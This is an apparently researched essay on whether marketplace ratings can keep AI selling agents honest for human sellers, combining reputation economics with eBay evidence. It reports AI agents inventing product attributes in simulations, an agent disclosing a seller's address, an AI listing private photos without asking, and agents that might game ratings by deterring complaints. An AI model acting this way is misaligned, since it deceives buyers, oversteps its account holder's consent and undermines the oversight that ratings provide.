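# Can marketplace reputation systems discipline AI agents acting for human sellers?

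## How marketplace ratings work, and what changes when an AI agent does the selling

A reputation system is the set of rules by which an online marketplace collects buyers' ratings of a seller, combines them, and shows or uses the result. On eBay, Amazon, Facebook Marketplace or Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China), most buyers deal with people they have never met and will probably never deal with again, so they rely on the seller's score instead of personal experience. Marketplaces built these systems for human sellers, on the assumption that the person who wrote the listing and packed the item would also bear the consequences of the score. That assumption is no longer safe, because AI systems now write listings, set prices and answer buyers from sellers' accounts. Whether ratings can still keep selling honest depends on how they kept human sellers honest.

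### Why buyers need a substitute for trust

A customer in a shop can inspect goods before paying, but an online buyer usually pays after seeing only a few photographs and the seller's description. The seller knows whether the battery lasts or the zip sticks, and the buyer doesn't. Economists distinguish two problems that this difference in knowledge causes.

Moral hazard is a seller's temptation to take less care or cheat because buyers cannot see what the seller does. A seller who has already been paid for a camera lens can wrap it in a sheet of newspaper instead of proper padding. The buyer finds out only if the lens arrives cracked, and even then may blame the courier.

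Adverse selection means that good sellers leave a market and bad ones stay because buyers cannot tell them apart. Suppose half the used phones on a site are sound and worth $200 to a buyer, while the other half have failing batteries and are worth $100. A buyer who can't tell the difference will pay about $150 at most. Owners of sound phones who won't accept less than $180 don't sell, while owners of failing phones are glad to. Once buyers realize this, the price falls towards $100. This can happen even if no seller lies.

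Both problems are easy to find in practice. *2025-2026年中国二手电商行业发展状况与消费者行为调研数据*, a survey of Chinese second-hand shoppers by the consultancy iiMedia Research, lists concealed information and goods that don't match their descriptions as frequent troubles, although more than 80 percent of respondents said they were satisfied with the platforms' service. The seller's reputation was among the things buyers cared about most, along with convenience and a reasonable price.

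Ratings address both problems by helping buyers tell good sellers from bad and by penalizing sellers later for carelessness that buyers could not have seen at the time.

### The seven links between a bad sale and better conduct

If a person selling refurbished phones describes one with a worn battery as "like new", seven things must happen, in order, before a rating changes what that person does next.

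1. **The seller acts.** The false description goes up, and the phone goes out.
2. **The buyer notices.** A phone that dies by noon gives itself away. Other goods do not. A credence attribute is a quality the buyer cannot check even after using the product: nobody can taste whether honey is organic.
3. **The buyer reports.** Leaving a rating takes time and earns the buyer nothing. Where sellers can rate buyers too, the buyer may also fear retaliation, which is a bad rating that a seller gives because the buyer gave one.
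4. **The platform combines reports.** The result may be an average, a percentage, a badge or a place in the search results. Since March 2026, Meta (2026) has also worked seller ratings into an AI-written summary at the top of a seller's Facebook Marketplace profile. Whatever the format, the platform has only a complaint signal to work from: the complaints and bad ratings it sees, which include mistakes and omit many real harms.
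5. **Later buyers respond.** They skip the seller, or offer less. They can do so only if scores differ enough to be informative, and rating inflation erodes the differences: scores rise over time without a matching rise in quality, until most sellers look alike.
6. **The seller loses income.**
7. **The seller changes conduct.** The next worn battery gets an honest description, because the lie now costs more than it brings in.

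Failures at each step of the rating process compound. If half of the cheated buyers notice and half of those leave a rating, three out of four false descriptions never affect the seller's score, however well the platform calculates it. A marketplace can partly make up for this if the few bad ratings that do arrive have serious consequences for the seller.

With a human seller, the step from lost income to changed conduct seems obvious. The person who lost the money also wrote the "like new" description, so they know what they did and can stop doing it.

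### Where delegation splits the chain

The account holder is the human seller whose marketplace account carries the rating. A selling agent is an AI system that lists items, negotiates or writes to buyers on the account holder's behalf.

If an AI agent handles the same phone sale, the account holder uploads some photographs and the agent writes that the phone is like new with excellent battery life. The buyer finds otherwise and leaves one star. These steps work as they do with a human seller, because the buyer can notice and complain without knowing that software wrote the description, and the platform adds the rating to the same account. The account holder's sales then fall because of what the agent wrote. But the agent doesn't depend on that income, so losing it won't change the agent's behaviour unless somebody has set the agent up to respond to the loss.

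One way to close the gap is for the account holder to give the agent new instructions, narrow what it may do, or drop it, much as a shopkeeper could with a careless assistant. But the account holder must first connect the bad rating with something the agent wrote, perhaps weeks earlier and among hundreds of messages. Records help, and *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes automated routines that keep full audit trails and stay within limits the seller sets. Westmoreland, an Amazon vice president, also reports that sellers accept the assistant's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. That could mean the recommendations are good, or that busy sellers approve whatever appears on the screen. Sellers who approve recommendations without checking them would struggle to trace a bad rating to its cause.

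The account holder also has to be free to drop the tool, which is not guaranteed. *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints* (Morton, 2026) describes sellers' complaints in September 2026 that eBay's mobile app forced them to use Magical Listing, a tool that turns a photograph into a draft listing. One family in Britain could not find a setting to turn it off, so they took a photograph of nothing to give the AI nothing to describe, and then deleted the picture.

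Ratings could also influence the agent directly. If the agent receives the score as an input, and its training or instructions lead it to weigh that score, a falling rating could change its behavior without a human stepping in. Amazon's assistant already has some of what this requires. It can monitor alerts about the health of a seller's account, and it keeps a lasting memory of each seller's business. But an agent that responds to its score might not become more honest, because it could raise the rating either by describing products more accurately or by persuading unhappy buyers not to leave one.

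The remaining route is through the developer, the company that builds the agent and can retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or remove some of its powers. The developer can fix a fault for every account at once, which no single account holder can do. It may also be the only party able to see a pattern, because a thousand sellers might each lose a little to the same fault and each blame one fussy customer. But its motive to act is weak, since its revenue does not depend on any one seller's ratings. On the big sites the developer is often the marketplace, which already holds the ratings and could act on them. Even there, responsibility can be divided. Amazon builds its assistant on Anthropic's Claude models, so a fault might lie in Amazon's instructions, which Amazon could fix, or in the underlying model, which Anthropic could fix.

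### Conduct that profits the account holder, and conduct that harms them

Misaligned conduct here means any action by a selling agent that its account holder did not want or that wrongs the buyer, whether or not it raises sales. This definition covers two different situations, and ratings affect them differently.

Some misaligned conduct profits the account holder at the buyer's expense. The clearest example is fabrication, where a listing claims that the product has an attribute it lacks. An agent that falsely says an old phone has a new battery may sell it faster and for more. The account holder, who never asked for the lie, sees only that business is good and has little reason to investigate. Conscience, refunds and the law may also give the account holder a reason to act, but within the marketplace the main one is the buyer's complaint. Reputation systems exist to hold sellers responsible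 for dishonesty, and delegation makes this harder because the account holder who is penalized may not know that the agent lied.

Other misaligned conduct harms the account holder. An agent might accept far too low a price, promise free delivery, or disclose private information. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes a case of the last kind, in which Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer a seller's pickup address and arranged a sale. A buyer who gets a bargain from an agent's mistake may well leave five stars. That rating is worse than none, because it rewards the account for conduct its owner would want stopped. The owner has a motive to stop such conduct even without ratings, but must first find out about it.

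An AI selling agent may do harm before there is a buyer to leave a rating. DoNews' *闲鱼的"双面"狂奔* (2026), a column drawing on other Chinese outlets, describes complaints from Xianyu users who had stored photographs of museum pieces in their personal space on the app. They said its AI identified the objects as merchandise, wrote sales copy, set prices and listed them for sale without asking. The column blames a design that treated users as having consented by default.

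An agent's mistakes can hurt both the buyer and the seller. When Morton's trade site, Value Added Resource, tested Magical Listing on a picture of a sea turtle mousepad, the tool first identified it as a decorative ceramic plaque and filled in the title and specifications to match. A buyer expecting ceramic would have been annoyed, and the seller would have faced a return. Both would want the listing corrected, and a bad rating would serve mainly as a late warning to the seller. Ratings matter much more when the agent's mistake is profitable, because the seller then has less reason to correct it.

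### What selling agents do in late 2026

Drafting listings is the most widespread use, and Xianyu offers the clearest count. More than 12 million users have published over 50 million items with its AI camera since public testing began, according to 观点网's *闲鱼披露超150万用户获持续稳定收入 上半年AI服务订单同比增157%* (2026). The app had 217 million monthly users in January 2026, many of whom only buy, so the camera has reached a sizeable minority of sellers. But the camera only helps a person list an item, which is far less than a full selling agent would do, and the figures don't show who handles the conversation afterwards.

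eBay measures its tool by output. Its chief executive, Jamie Iannone, told an investor conference in September that Magical Listing had led to 50 percent more listings per lister in the United States, as Morton reports. Xianyu makes a similar claim about sales. In IT之家's *闲鱼：2026年第二季度日活增加23%、订单增加29%，AI成核心增长动力* (2026), the company names AI, including automatic pricing and descriptions, as the core reason its orders grew 29 percent year on year in the second quarter. Daily users grew 23 percent over the same period, however, which leaves a rise of only about 5 percent in orders per user. AI may have drawn some of those users in, but the figures cannot settle how many.

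Sellers delegate more when they let AI answer buyers, because the replies go directly to the other party in the sale. On Facebook Marketplace, sellers can have Meta AI draft and send replies to questions about availability, using the description, price and pickup location in the listing. They can preview and edit these replies when they create the listing. Meta says Marketplace gets more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the United States and Canada, but does not say how many use the AI tools. In June, Xianyu was testing a seller assistant that handles more tasks with a limited group. According to 读佳's *闲鱼内测两大AI助手"鱼买买""鱼卖卖"，丁健的AI版图复现* (2026), the assistant diagnoses weak listings, writes and prices new ones, handles orders and answers common questions around the clock. By November, Xianyu was promoting agents for both buyers and sellers.

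Amazon's version focuses on running the business. From September 2026, its Seller Assistant can restock and adjust prices continuously, even when the seller is not logged in. Over 90 percent of Amazon's selling partners have access to the assistant's capabilities, but Westmoreland counts active users only in the hundreds of thousands. Amazon says it is building for "millions of sellers."

Marketplaces are more restrictive about agents that other companies build. eBay's user agreement bars AI bots that place orders without human review, and *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reported in November that the site had begun blocking some outside agents from browsing. These restrictions mainly affect agents that shop, but they suggest that, for now, a seller's agent will often be one the marketplace supplies.

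None of these counts separates out the sales that an agent handled from listing to agreed price without a person approving any step. Such sales are possible. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office experiment, agents acting for 69 employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval.

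## Theory: when ratings keep a seller honest, and what delegation does to the argument

Economists explain honest selling by comparing the immediate gain from cheating a buyer with the future income that cheating puts at risk. For a human seller, this comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic. Handing the selling to an AI agent changes some of the terms and adds a new cost.

### The honesty condition

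Suppose a seller of refurbished phones earns 10 on an honest sale and 15 on a dishonest one. Buyers expose a dishonest sale with probability p, and exposure ends all the seller's later trade. The discount factor, d, is the value today of 1 earned on the next sale. It is below 1 because people are impatient and the next sale may never happen. If a seller doesn't mind waiting but has a one-in-ten chance of quitting after each sale, d is 0.9.

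An endless run of honest sales is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). Without today's 10, the future part is worth d × 10/(1 − d). One lie adds 5 today and wipes out that future part with probability p. Honesty therefore pays if

p × d × 10/(1 − d) ≥ 5

When d is 0.9, future trade is worth 90, and p needs to be only about 0.056, so the seller stays honest even if just one lie in eighteen is discovered. When d is 0.5, future trade is worth 10, and p must be at least 0.5. The same thresholds apply to a seller who plans to lie on every sale until somebody notices.

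A small business might have a d of 0.9, and someone clearing out a flat might have a d of 0.5. Ratings do much less to keep the person clearing out a flat honest, and that person is also an obvious customer for a tool that turns a photograph into a listing.

The strongest assumption here is that exposure ends all later trade, since one bad rating seldom closes a business. If exposure costs the patient seller a tenth of later income, the seller stands to lose 9 instead of 90, and the chance of exposure, p, must be at least 0.56 to deter a lie worth 5. If it costs a twentieth, the loss is 4.5, and even certain exposure would not deter that lie.

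### Why a good name must earn a premium

The condition also assumes that later trade is worth keeping. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that is true. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that all buyers hear about any cheating before they next shop.

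Even with such well-informed buyers, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. A firm that earns no profit on honest sales loses nothing when those sales stop. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality that they can check before purchase. To get anything better, they must pay a price far enough above the costs a firm could recover by leaving the business that the margin on all future sales is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this margin to "protection money".

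If the phone seller could earn 8 per phone by supplying a trade-in shop, exclusion from the marketplace would cost only 2 per sale. With d at 0.9, the future stake falls from 90 to 18, and p must be at least 0.28. If the shop pays as well as the marketplace, no value of p is high enough. AI tools that make listing cheaper may bring in more sellers and lower margins, which would weaken ratings even if every agent behaved perfectly.

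A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat collects the premium too. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still deters cheating unless cheating lets the firm increase its output by more than a certain multiple, which is twenty times its honest output at a real interest rate of 5 percent. A maker of appliance motors could hardly expand that much, but an account might if it advertises phones it doesn't have and uses an agent that writes listings in seconds.

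### Known endings

A seller making its last sale has no future trade to lose, so it cheats however large the premium. If buyers know which sale is the last, they will pay only for minimum quality. The seller then has no profitable sale to protect when it makes the one before, so it cheats there too, and so on back to the first sale. Klein and Leffler point out that this argument requires buyers to know when the seller will stop trading. If they know only that every seller leaves eventually, some of them will lose money to a seller that cheats before leaving, but paying for quality can still be worthwhile on average.

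A seller who privately knows when they will stop selling still has a reason to cheat at the end, and eBay sellers' feedback tends to worsen before they leave. Delegation adds new end dates, because an account holder may set an agent to clear some stock by Friday, or a developer may plan to replace the agent next month. If the agent counts only the results of its current task, its d is effectively zero on the final sale, even though the account will keep trading and carry any bad rating.

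### Cheap new identities

Klein and Leffler also assumed that a disgraced firm could not come back under a new name, but online it often can. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens to cooperation when anyone can change names for free.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name. Some players leave each period and newcomers take their places. Players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous period, as long as names are permanent. If players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer.

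Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first. This gives players a reason to keep their old names, but it hurts genuine newcomers as well as cheats who return under new names. When a tenth of the players leave each period, players lose about 5 percent of the value of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players.

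If rebuilding a record costs the phone seller less than the old account is worth, that cost is now the penalty for exposure. Suppose slow early sales on a new account cost the equivalent of 20 today. Then p must be at least 0.25 to deter the lie. If starting again costs less than 5, ratings cannot deter it at all.

An entry fee could raise that cost, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats may shut out poorer honest people. They prefer an intermediary that certifies one pseudonym per person, using encryption so that even the intermediary cannot tell whose it is. Large marketplaces instead check payment details or business credentials and ban the person behind the account.

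Those checks make the account holder's identity durable, but not the agent's. If a marketplace gave agents their own ratings, a developer could retire a badly rated agent and relaunch the same model under another name. The rating would have to follow the developer to have much effect.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, examine markets where an AI agent holds its own reputation and can abandon it. Their main application is trading on blockchains, where anyone can create an identity without permission. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which increases both its future fees and the amount it could steal today. When reputation changes slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, a better name makes theft more tempting if

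share it can steal > fee share/(1 − d)

In their numerical example, the agent can steal 70 percent of the money it handles and earns an honest fee of 6 percent. With d at 0.9, the right-hand side is 60 percent, which is below 70, so temptation grows as the agent's reputation improves. With d at 0.95, it is 120 percent, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. Growing temptation undermines the common assumption that the best-rated seller is always the safest, although it doesn't mean that cheating is already worthwhile. A trusted account may attract much larger orders than a new one, giving the agent much more to steal.

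### Ratings that contain mistakes

Honest sellers get bad ratings too. Suppose each honest sale carries a 5 percent chance that a mistaken complaint ends the phone seller's trade. The seller can then expect less future trade, and honesty no longer guarantees keeping it. With d at 0.9, the chance of exposing a lie must rise from about 0.056 to 0.13 before honesty pays.

Noise also limits how long a reputation can last, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) show in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. In their model, one long-lived seller faces a succession of buyers who each buy once. The seller is either committed, meaning it always behaves in the same honest way, or ordinary, meaning it does whatever is most profitable. Buyers see a public signal, such as a rating, but any conduct can lead to any rating. Cripps and colleagues prove that buyers eventually learn that an ordinary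 seller is ordinary, if honest conduct would not be in its interest in a one-off sale.

The reason is that one bad rating barely changes the mind of a buyer who is already convinced the seller is committed. Suppose committed sellers get bad ratings on 5 percent of sales and careless ones on 15 percent. A buyer who thinks the seller is equally likely to be either will, after one bad rating, put the chance of a committed seller at 25 percent. A buyer who was 99.9 percent sure will still be 99.7 percent sure. The seller can then be careless on a sale with almost no damage to its reputation. It does this repeatedly, and over many sales buyers learn from the ratings that it is not committed. If buyers could see conduct perfectly, the first lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely.

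This theorem is about what buyers believe, and it doesn't imply that every old account turns to fraud. A marketplace can still deter cheating with rules, such as suspending accounts that collect too many complaints. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, a seller earns 2 per period when it is honest and buyers trust it, and 1 when buyers no longer trust it. Suppose good ratings follow 90 percent of honest sales and 20 percent of dishonest ones. Even if buyers know the seller is ordinary, the paper's formula allows a very patient seller to average as much as 1.86, so most of the benefit of trust is still achievable with noisy ratings.

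They also suggest that reputations can last if buyers keep having reason to wonder whether the seller has changed. Delegation could give them that reason, since an account holder may switch to a new agent or a developer may update the old one. Recent ratings would then matter even on an account with thousands of good ones. But buyers would have to know about the change, and a marketplace that averages ratings over many years would hide how the current agent has performed.

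### What supervision is worth to the account holder

A person who writes their own listings can avoid lying at no cost beyond the lost 5. An account holder with a selling agent has to find the lies before stopping them, and that takes time or money. Checking is worthwhile if

m × s × (L − g) ≥ c

The terms are:

- m is the share of sales in which the agent misbehaves.
- s is the share of that misconduct that supervision prevents.
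- L is the later income the account holder can expect to lose through ratings when the agent misbehaves.
- g is what the account holder gains immediately from the misconduct, and is negative if the misconduct costs them money.
- c is the cost of supervising one sale, whether or not the agent misbehaves in it.

This example assumes that the agent misbehaves in one sale in five, that supervision stops half of that misbehavior, and that checking costs 0.30 per sale. As before, future trade is worth 90 and ends if misbehavior is exposed. In three of the cases below, the agent falsely claims that a phone has a new battery. In the other, it sells a phone for 8 too little, and the buyer leaves a good rating.

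| Agent's conduct | Immediate gain (g) | Expected rating loss (L) | Benefit of supervision per sale | Worth 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False battery claim, 10% chance of exposure | 5 | 9.0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| False battery claim, 8% chance of exposure | 5 | 7.2 | 0.22 | No |
| False battery claim, 4% chance of exposure | 5 | 3.6 | −0.14 | No, even if free |
| Price 8 too low | −8 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |

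At an 8 percent chance of exposure, a self-interested person writing their own listing would tell the truth, because 8 percent is above the original threshold of 5.6 percent. An account holder who delegates the listing to an agent would still let it lie, because with these numbers supervision becomes worthwhile only when the chance of exposure reaches about 8.9 percent. Between the two thresholds, ratings can discipline a human seller but not an agent acting for one. Making agents easier to check narrows this gap. An audit trail like the one Amazon offers its sellers could help if sellers look at it.

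At 4 percent, cheaper checking makes no difference, because the lie is profitable even after its damage to the rating. An account holder who cares only about money therefore has no reason to stop it. To change that, a marketplace would have to make exposure more likely or more expensive.

The underpriced phone is a mistake worth preventing even without ratings. But whether the inequality holds depends on what the account holder believes. An account holder who thinks the mistake happens in one sale in fifty will put the benefit of checking at 0.08 per sale and won't check.

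Reputation could also determine how much an agent is allowed to do, which would not rely on anyone's fear of losing money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "graduated authority", under which agents with poor reputations face caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight, while well-regarded agents work with little intervention. A cap limits the damage even if the agent does not respond to its score. The paper also proposes audits that can distinguish an agent's failures from malicious instructions. Without them, an account holder could tell an agent to lie and then blame the software.

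### Many sellers, one model

In the argument so far, each account holder bears the whole rating loss. That is unrealistic if buyers start to distrust AI-written listings in general. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models groups whose members are judged partly by each other's conduct. Buyers see an individual's history imperfectly, so they also rely on what they know about the group.

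Suppose a thousand sellers use agents built on the same model. Each false battery claim makes buyers slightly warier of all thousand, which costs the sellers 20 in total. The seller whose agent made the claim loses only 0.02 of this amount. If the claim earns that seller 5 and the expected loss from its own rating is 3.6, it gains 1.38 by tolerating the claim. But if all thousand agents make one such claim, each seller loses 20 from buyers' reduced trust and ends up 18.6 worse off. Sellers would therefore gladly agree to all check their agents, but none has a reason to do so alone.

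Tirole wrote about people who each decide how to behave, but agents that share a model are likely to share its faults. An update could make a thousand accounts misdescribe batteries in the same week. The developer could fix them all at once, but its incentive depends on whether buyers and sellers can trace the problem to its model. If buyers can't tell which listings came from which model, or which were written by hand, they may distrust careful sellers as well, and the developer will bear little of the harm.

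Tirole's model also suggests that a temporary rise in the profit from corruption can do lasting harm. People who cheat during that period damage their own records and then have less reason to be honest. Buyers cannot tell them apart from newcomers, so newcomers face suspicion too and gain little by behaving well. If people leave the group slowly enough, corruption persists long after the extra profit has gone.

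A developer can replace a faulty model overnight, which ought to make recovery easier, but the ratings it damaged remain on the sellers' accounts. A seller whose score has already fallen sharply has less future trade to protect, so L is smaller and supervision is harder to justify. Sellers might therefore check the new model less than they checked the old one.

Firms partly solve this problem with human staff by monitoring them. As Tirole observes, a car buyer doesn't know who assembled the car, but the manufacturer can dismiss a careless worker, and the worker's fear of dismissal protects the brand. An account holder can also stop using a bad agent, but the threat of being dropped deters misconduct only if somebody has set the agent up to respond to it, or if enough sellers leave to hurt the developer.

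### An agent that maximises long-run profit

One objection is that the account holder could tell the agent to maximise the account's long-run profit. If the agent did so perfectly, it would weigh the future 90 just as a human seller does, and the original condition would hold at a p of 0.056 without supervision.

The logic is sound, but the agent would need a lot of information. It must know whether its claims are true, and three photographs won't show the condition of a battery. It must also know roughly how often lies are discovered and what happens when they are. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent but the agent estimates 3 percent, it will expect to lose 2.7 instead of 9, and will lie to gain 5.

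The agent also needs memory because, like the account holder, it has to connect a late complaint with an old message. An agent that starts each conversation afresh can follow a rule against lying, but it cannot learn from experience that lying leads to complaints.

Finally, the agent must forecast how far a lower score will reduce sales and how long the account will keep trading. Better forecasts won't always make it more honest. If it learns that the account holder is closing the business next month, its instructions now favour cheating, because the account is in its last period and a lower score can do little to reduce future sales.

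Simulations suggest that current agents don't reliably make these connections unaided. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that a falling score alone barely changed how often AI merchants invented product attributes. The merchants invented far fewer when the software responded to each fall with a note telling them to consider their rating and sales. Without lasting memory, they went back to inventing attributes once the score recovered.

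Other results are harder to interpret. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers were dishonest both by default and when told to maximise their own economic position. But the AI buyers focused mainly on price, so dishonesty may have been the profitable choice. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave AI sellers a lasting memory of their profits and ratings, but the sellers still misrepresented quality when ratings were the only restraint. They may have planned poorly, or correctly calculated that the ratings were too weak.

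A perfect profit maximiser would still lie whenever the condition fails. It would describe batteries truthfully, because buyers soon notice a bad one, but it would call ordinary honey organic, because buyers would never find out. It could also learn which lies buyers miss by analysing thousands of complaints, more data than most human sellers have.

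## Marketplace records: what ratings do to sales and seller conduct

Honest selling pays only if a bad rating costs the seller enough. Economists can't determine that cost from theory alone, so they have tried to estimate it from marketplace records since eBay's early years. Simply comparing the sales of highly rated and poorly rated sellers can overstate the effect of ratings, because sellers with high scores may also take better photographs, answer questions faster and stock better goods, which would raise their sales too.

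### One dealer behind eight accounts

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who dealt in vintage postcards, had an eBay account with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings. He made up 200 pairs of postcard lots, matched by subject and value, and a random device determined which lot in each pair went to the established account and which to a new one. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart, with the same information in slightly different layouts, so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment. Swanson packed, shipped and answered questions in the same way throughout.

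The established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. The team dropped two pairs with mismatched starting prices, leaving 198. The established account did better in 81 pairs and a new account in 58. In the rest, the two tied or neither lot sold. Taking prices and unsold lots together, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1 percent more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot.

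That estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 19 percent. Treating lots that sold at the minimum bid differently raises the estimate to nearly 20 percent. Some of the premium may also have come from bidders' past experience with the seller instead of the public score. People who had already left feedback for Swanson's established account made up 24 percent of the bidding on its lots, but only 11 percent on the new accounts' lots.

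The design matters for delegation because it separated the score from the seller's conduct. Buyers paid different prices for the same dealer's work, so they were responding to the account. They would presumably still have paid the premium if Swanson had handed the old account to a careless AI agent, at least until complaints appeared.

Whether an 8.1 percent premium is enough to keep a seller honest depends on how many more sales the seller expects to make. A seller who takes $15 and ships nothing would need to lose the $1.23 premium on 13 later sales before the theft stopped being profitable, even if one complaint wiped out the whole premium. Swanson listed dozens of items in a typical week, so he could make 13 sales quickly, but someone clearing out a flat may never make more than that. Resnick and colleagues did not claim that the premium was large enough to prevent cheating. They had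 no figures for what a seller could earn by cheating, or for how many times a seller could cheat before the reputation collapsed.

### A warning that buyers did not see

The same team also tested bad ratings. They bought lots from three of their own new accounts and left one or two complaints on each, saying that the item was not as described or was in worse condition than listed. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs, with one lot in each pair on an account with complaints and the other on a clean one. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the accounts with complaints sold 14. In the pairs where buyers' willingness to pay differed, it was higher for the account with complaints in 11 and for the clean account in 9. The team had expected a penalty for bad ratings but could not detect one.

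Buyers had good reason to care about such complaints. Resnick and colleagues looked at eBay transactions from one day in February 1999, focusing on sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings. Sellers with no earlier neutral or negative ratings received one on 0.71 percent of their sales. Sellers with exactly one received another on 2.5 percent of theirs, more than three times the rate.

A sample of 35 pairs could easily miss a small penalty, and the planted complaints were vague and came from accounts with no history. But Resnick and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that eBay's listing page showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so buyers had to click through to find a complaint. They point to evidence that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

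If that explanation is right, a platform can strengthen or weaken the penalty for misconduct without collecting more ratings. The AI-written summaries that Meta now places on Marketplace profiles could have the same effect, because a summary could open with a complaint about false descriptions or leave it out.

### How typical the premium is

The eBay experiment covered one dealer and one kind of collectible. *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2021) pooled 107 studies and confirmed that sellers with better reputations get higher prices and sell more. It also found that the size of the effect varies across studies by more than chance would explain.

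The fifteen older studies that Resnick and colleagues reviewed had varied results. In one, golf club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than newcomers, over 10 percent of the average price. In another, a seller's third negative rating cut the price of collectible coins by 11 percent. Three of the studies found no effect from positive ratings.

Researchers have since enlarged the pooled dataset to 406 estimates from 125 papers. The average effects are small, and the effect of negative ratings on the number of items sold is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Good ratings increase a seller's chance of a sale and sales volume more in China than in the United States. Ratings also affect the prices of used goods less than those of new ones, which is surprising because buyers of used goods have more to worry about. This may be because used items are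 often nearly unique, which leaves buyers few sellers to choose from. If so, ratings would only weakly restrain sellers in many of the sales for which people use Xianyu's AI camera.

Ratings may be working even when the premium is small. Jiao (2023), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets*, argues that a reputation system may work mainly by attracting and keeping trustworthy sellers. Once most sellers are reliable, buyers have little reason to pay extra for a high score. Klein and Leffler, who argue that sellers need a premium to stay honest, assume in their model that nobody values honesty for its own sake. If most sellers do value it, a market could work with a much smaller premium.

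Delegation is a particular problem for a market of that kind. Years of ratings may have selected sellers who describe their goods truthfully out of habit or conscience, but an AI agent that writes the descriptions for them has not gone through that selection. The small premium that was enough for the seller may not cover the cost of checking what the agent writes.

### Sales after a first bad rating

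*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time. Comparing sellers with their own past controls for many of the lasting differences between them, such as a talent for photography. Sales grew 5 percent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank 8 percent a week after it. At those rates, a seller making 100 sales a week would make about 122 a week after four weeks of growth, or about 72 after four weeks of decline.

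This is a much larger penalty than the postcard experiment found, but the two results are hard to compare. Resnick and colleagues planted complaints at random on a handful of new accounts, so nothing else about those accounts changed at the same time. The sellers in Cabral and Hortaçsu's records received complaints about actual problems. A seller who falls ill may ship late, earn a bad rating and list fewer items the following month. A discouraged seller may also list fewer items before any buyer cuts back. Some of the drop in sales could therefore come from sellers listing less rather than buyers avoiding them, and sales figures alone can't separate the two. A count of new listings would help, because a fall in sales per listing would point to buyers.

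The measured size of the drop also depends on how closely feedback tracks sales, because the study's data came from feedback histories, which record a sale only if somebody rates it.

### Why later complaints come faster

Cabral and Hortaçsu found that after a seller's first negative rating, later ones arrived 25 percent faster. If the first took 50 weeks, the next would take about 40. Later negative ratings also hurt sales far less than the first did.

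These findings are consistent with sellers making less effort after a first complaint. A seller with a spotless record has a lot to lose from one complaint, so it is worth double-checking the description and paying for a sturdier box. The first complaint removes much of that record's value, so the same spending on a box now protects less income. The seller stops taking these precautions, and complaints come faster. If ratings only revealed how careful each seller had always been, a first complaint would give no reason for the next to come sooner. Falling sales should even have slowed complaints, since there were fewer buyers to complain.

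But buyers could produce the same pattern, with bad ratings coming in faster, even if the seller's goods and service haven't changed. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) uses eBay data to show that buyers become more likely to leave a rating after someone else has left a negative one, especially if they are dissatisfied themselves. A buyer who would otherwise have ignored a scratched lens may leave a bad rating after seeing that another customer had the same problem.

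A faulty batch of chargers or a new courier can also cause several complaints in quick succession, even if the first has no effect on the seller. Selection is another problem, because sellers who quit after one bad rating never receive a second. Those who stay and collect several may be the ones who care least about their score.

Returns and delivery times would help distinguish these explanations, because they depend less on buyers' willingness to post a rating. If returns rise after the first complaint, the seller or the stock has probably got worse. If only the ratings get worse, buyers have probably become more willing to complain.

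Accounts run by AI agents could provide another test. An agent with fixed instructions and no access to the score cannot become discouraged by a bad rating. If complaints about its account still came 25 percent faster after a bad rating, with the same stock and software version, buyers' behaviour would be the likelier cause. If complaints no longer sped up, that would support the effort explanation for human sellers. The account holder's attention would also have to stay constant, because people who supervise an agent can become discouraged too.

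### Conduct before leaving

Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their career average. In theory, sellers who know they are about to quit will behave worse, but the cause could run the other way, with a string of complaints driving out a seller who had planned to stay. A business failing for other reasons might also ship late and then close.

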